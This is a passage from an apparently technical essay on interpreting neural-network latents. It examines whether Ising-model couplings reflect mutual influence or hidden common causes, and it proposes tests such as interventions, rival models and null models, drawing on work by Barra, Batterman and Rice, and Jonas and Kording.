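$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, s_i s_j\Big),$$

which is an Ising model with couplings $J_{ij} = w_i w_j$. Adding a field to each unit leaves the argument unchanged. The two models agree on every pattern, so no amount of data on which units fire together can distinguish them.

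The hidden variable $z$ is Gaussian only for a given firing pattern. Its overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians. For three units with weights of 1, 47 per cent of the mixture is centred on 3, another 47 per cent on −3, and the rest on 1 and −1. If we draw $z$ from this mixture and then set each unit independently given $z$, we get exactly the Ising probabilities. Two main humps are a plausible assumption for a topic, since most texts are either clearly about cooking or clearly not.

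With other hidden variables, the match is usually only approximate. If $z$ can only be 1 or −1, adding up the two cases gives $2\cosh a$ in place of the integral, and

$$\ln \cosh a = \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{a^4}{12} + \dots$$

The first term again gives pairwise couplings, but the second also contains interactions among four units. *A walk in the statistical mechanical formulation of neural networks* (2014) similarly finds that the Hopfield network is the leading contribution to a Boltzmann machine, which has hidden units.

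In *On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2011), Barra, Bernacchia and colleagues proved the exact result for any number of continuous hidden variables. Each hidden variable adds its own product of weights to the coupling, which reproduces Hopfield's rule with each variable's weights as a stored pattern. They also simulated the version with hidden variables, using 1,000 visible units. It could no longer recall patterns at about 60 hidden variables with moderate noise and about 140 with low noise, as the theory of Hopfield networks predicts.

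With enough hidden variables, we can rewrite any Ising model this way, even one with negative couplings. Because $s_i^2 = 1$, adding the same constant to each diagonal entry of the coupling table doesn't change any probability, and if the constant is large enough, the table becomes a sum of such products. *Ising distribution as a latent variable model* (Wohrer, 2018) takes this view of the Ising distribution. *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) shows that three explanations of the same associations are mathematically equivalent.

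A fit can still rule out particular hidden causes. *Network Psychometrics* notes that a hidden cause shared by several variables should connect all of them to each other in the fitted network. With a single continuous cause of the kind above, the couplings also have to satisfy

$$J_{12} J_{34} = J_{13} J_{24} = J_{14} J_{23},$$

because each product equals $w_1 w_2 w_3 w_4$. For ten latents, ten weights have to account for 45 couplings, which is a demanding test. A chain of three units with no coupling between its ends fails it. But two hidden variables can produce the chain, if one affects the first two units and the other affects the last two. The missing link rules out a single common cause, but not hidden causes in general.

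### Forcing a unit to be active

We can distinguish the two mechanisms by switching a unit on ourselves. In the example with three units and weights of 1, when one unit happens to be active, each of the others is active 97 per cent of the time under either mechanism. If the units interact, the others should still be active 97 per cent of the time when we force the first unit to be active. If a hidden cause sets each unit separately, forcing one unit doesn't affect that cause, so the others are active only half the time.

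The 97 per cent follows from a theorem by Lauritzen and Richardson, which *Intervention in undirected Ising graphs and the partition function* (2019) applies to the Ising model. If influences run both ways along each link, the other units have the same probabilities whether a unit is forced into a state or observed in it. This is not true in general when influences run only one way. The theorem therefore lets us predict the effects of interventions from ordinary co-activation counts.

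The invented latents A and B from the first table have base rates of 2 and 1 per cent. B is active on 25 per cent of the tokens where A is active, and A on 50 per cent of B's. The next table shows what we would expect under three mechanisms if we could force either latent to be active.

| Mechanism | B active when we force A on | A active when we force B on |
|---|---|---|
| A and B influence each other as in an Ising model | 25% | 50% |
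| A hidden cause activates both | 1% | 2% |
| A influences B, but B does not influence A | 25% | 2% |

Even a clear response would not show that two units interact directly. In the machine that Barra and colleagues simulated, the visible and hidden units affect each other, so forcing one visible unit on changes the hidden units, which then change the other visible units. To distinguish this indirect effect from a direct coupling, we would also have to hold the hidden units fixed.

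### Why latents are imperfect switches

Researchers usually switch on a latent by adding its decoder direction to the activation vector. If they then rerun the encoder at the same layer, other latents may become active because their encoder directions overlap with the added one. Suppose we add latent A's decoder direction at strength 5, and its dot product with latent B's encoder direction is 0.3. B's input rises by 1.5, which may be enough to activate it and make it seem to respond to A, even though the language model has not yet computed anything from the changed vector.

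Measuring the response in later layers is better but does not fully solve the problem. The residual stream carries the added vector forward, so the vector can activate latents in those layers through the same kind of overlap. Researchers would need to calculate how much each later latent would respond if the vector passed through unchanged, then look for a response beyond that.

The intervention may also change more than the intended feature. For example, the decoder direction of the latent for "short" included part of the direction for words that start with S. A lack of response is ambiguous because a small intervention may stay within an activation plateau, and a large one may put the model in a state that no text produces.

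Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing the suspected hidden cause, because text is easy to edit. Suppose a latent for "oven" often fires together with one for cooking times, and the topic is the suspected cause. Researchers could compare recipes that mention an oven with recipes that do not, and with factory reports that do. If the second latent fires on both kinds of recipe but not on the factory reports, the topic probably explains why the two latents fire together. This test has the opposite weakness, since changing the topic also changes many other words.

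### When the details don't matter

Some philosophers argue that a model can explain without corresponding to a mechanism. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that a very simplified model can explain a pattern if we know why the details it leaves out are irrelevant. One of their examples is a simulated fluid whose particles hop between points on a grid. Real molecules don't move this way, but the simulation reproduces the large-scale flow of real fluids because that flow doesn't depend on most molecular details. According to Batterman and Rice, the simulation explains the flow because those details are irrelevant, not because the grid and the fluid have features in common.

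For example, when many features are active, the interference on a readout is a sum of many small contributions. If these are roughly independent and none dominates, the sum approximately follows a bell curve, whether the individual strengths are on-off or spread between 0 and 1. A model that keeps only the mean and variance can therefore explain the typical size of the errors without representing any particular feature.

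Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, applies this view to the brain. She argues that Batterman's account can accommodate an explanation from neuroscience that Kaplan and Craver's requirement cannot. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, raises related difficulties for the requirement with examples from computational neuroscience.

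To use this defence, researchers have to identify a class of systems that differ in their details but show the same pattern. They also need an argument for why the differences don't affect the pattern, and some idea of which changes would affect it. A simple model that happens to fit the data meets none of these conditions.

Schwab and colleagues' explanation of Zipf's law comes close to constraining the mechanism, because it covers a broad class of systems and identifies a change that breaks the law. The polygons in the toy model constrain the mechanism less, because their arrangement depends on details such as the correlations between features and how errors are scored during training.

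Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that this account makes explanation too symmetric. Although the grid simulation and real fluids belong to the same class, the simulation helps to explain the fluids and not the reverse. He also argues that the account may turn into the view it opposes, that a model explains its target through the features they share. He denies that anyone who appeals to shared features must also explain why so many systems have them.

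Batterman and Rice's argument for irrelevance relies on the renormalization group, a set of mathematical techniques for finding which small-scale details still matter at larger scales. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, argues that these techniques cannot, at least by themselves, answer the questions that a minimal model is supposed to answer.

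Even if Batterman and Rice are right, their defence does not help researchers identify a mechanism. If every system in a class produces Zipf's law regardless of its details, we cannot use the law to identify which of those systems we have.

### Testing the methods on a known mechanism

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, far better data than anyone has for a brain.

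"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports the effects of disabling each transistor, one at a time, in a simulated chip that ran three video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game from starting. Some of the others were necessary for just one game. Transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and the games differ in which operations they need, but a naive researcher might conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". An intervention can therefore give a true causal result that suggests the wrong function.

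Most pairs among 64 of the chip's transistors were only weakly correlated, yet a model of independent transistors badly mispredicted how many would switch on together. The salamander retina showed the same combination. Jonas and Kording note that the interactions in the chip are very simple, so we can infer little from this pattern about the kind of interactions that produce it. The chip's average activity also had the power-law spectrum that neuroscientists often take as a sign of criticality.

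Other methods recovered some real structure but did not reveal how the processor executes a program. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all transistors with six components, some followed the processor's clock and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. A method that infers influences from how well one signal predicts another correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

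The chip is an imperfect stand-in for a neural network. Engineers designed it around a few reusable parts, whereas training may produce a different kind of organisation. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains, and their data cover only the start of each game. Their result still shows that these methods can produce impressive structure without revealing how a system computes, although it does not show that the same methods fail on language models.

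Heap and colleagues' random transformers raise a similar concern about latents that are easy to describe. Toy models have a known mechanism, but their results may depend on how researchers built them. For example, the original toy model used mostly independent features, and Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic data combined manifolds at random, so both leave out the correlations found in real text.

Researchers could test the methods more directly on a toy network. They could build one version in which some features activate others in a later layer, and another in which a shared topic activates all of them. They would adjust the two versions until the co-activation counts matched, then give the activations to colleagues who do not know which version is which. If the colleagues could not tell the versions apart, it would be hard to trust the same methods on a language model.

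### Four tests for a proposed mechanism

Suppose an Ising model has strong couplings among ten latents that fire together in recipes. Researchers could use four tests to check whether those latents influence each other.

1. Compare the group with a null model. Shuffle the firings as in the stricter null model for hubs, then fit the couplings again. Couplings that survive the shuffling do not depend on which latents actually fired together. Repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, too.

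2. Fit a rival model. For example, suppose 5 per cent of the tokens come from recipes. Each latent fires on 10 per cent of those tokens and 0.1 per cent of the others, independently within each kind of text. Over the whole collection, any two latents fire together 14 times as often as chance predicts, but within either kind of text they do so only as often as chance. Researchers should therefore check whether the couplings remain when they analyse recipes separately. They should also compare the two models on text that neither fit used.

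3. Make a prediction that the fit did not use. A model fitted to pairs can predict how often four latents fire together, or how often pairs do so in another genre. The most useful predictions are ones on which the rival models disagree. Success on a small group of rarely active latents counts for little, as Roudi and colleagues warned.

4. Intervene, and predict the size of the effect beforehand. If the couplings describe mutual influence, forcing one latent on should raise the others' activity by about as much as the co-activation counts imply. Compare this with an equally large push along another latent's direction, chosen to have a similar base rate and similar overlaps with the rest of the group. Then repeat the test in the opposite direction, where the order of the layers allows it, because an Ising coupling requires influence both ways. If the intervention has no effect, try several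 strengths before ruling out an influence, since the smaller pushes may not leave the plateau.
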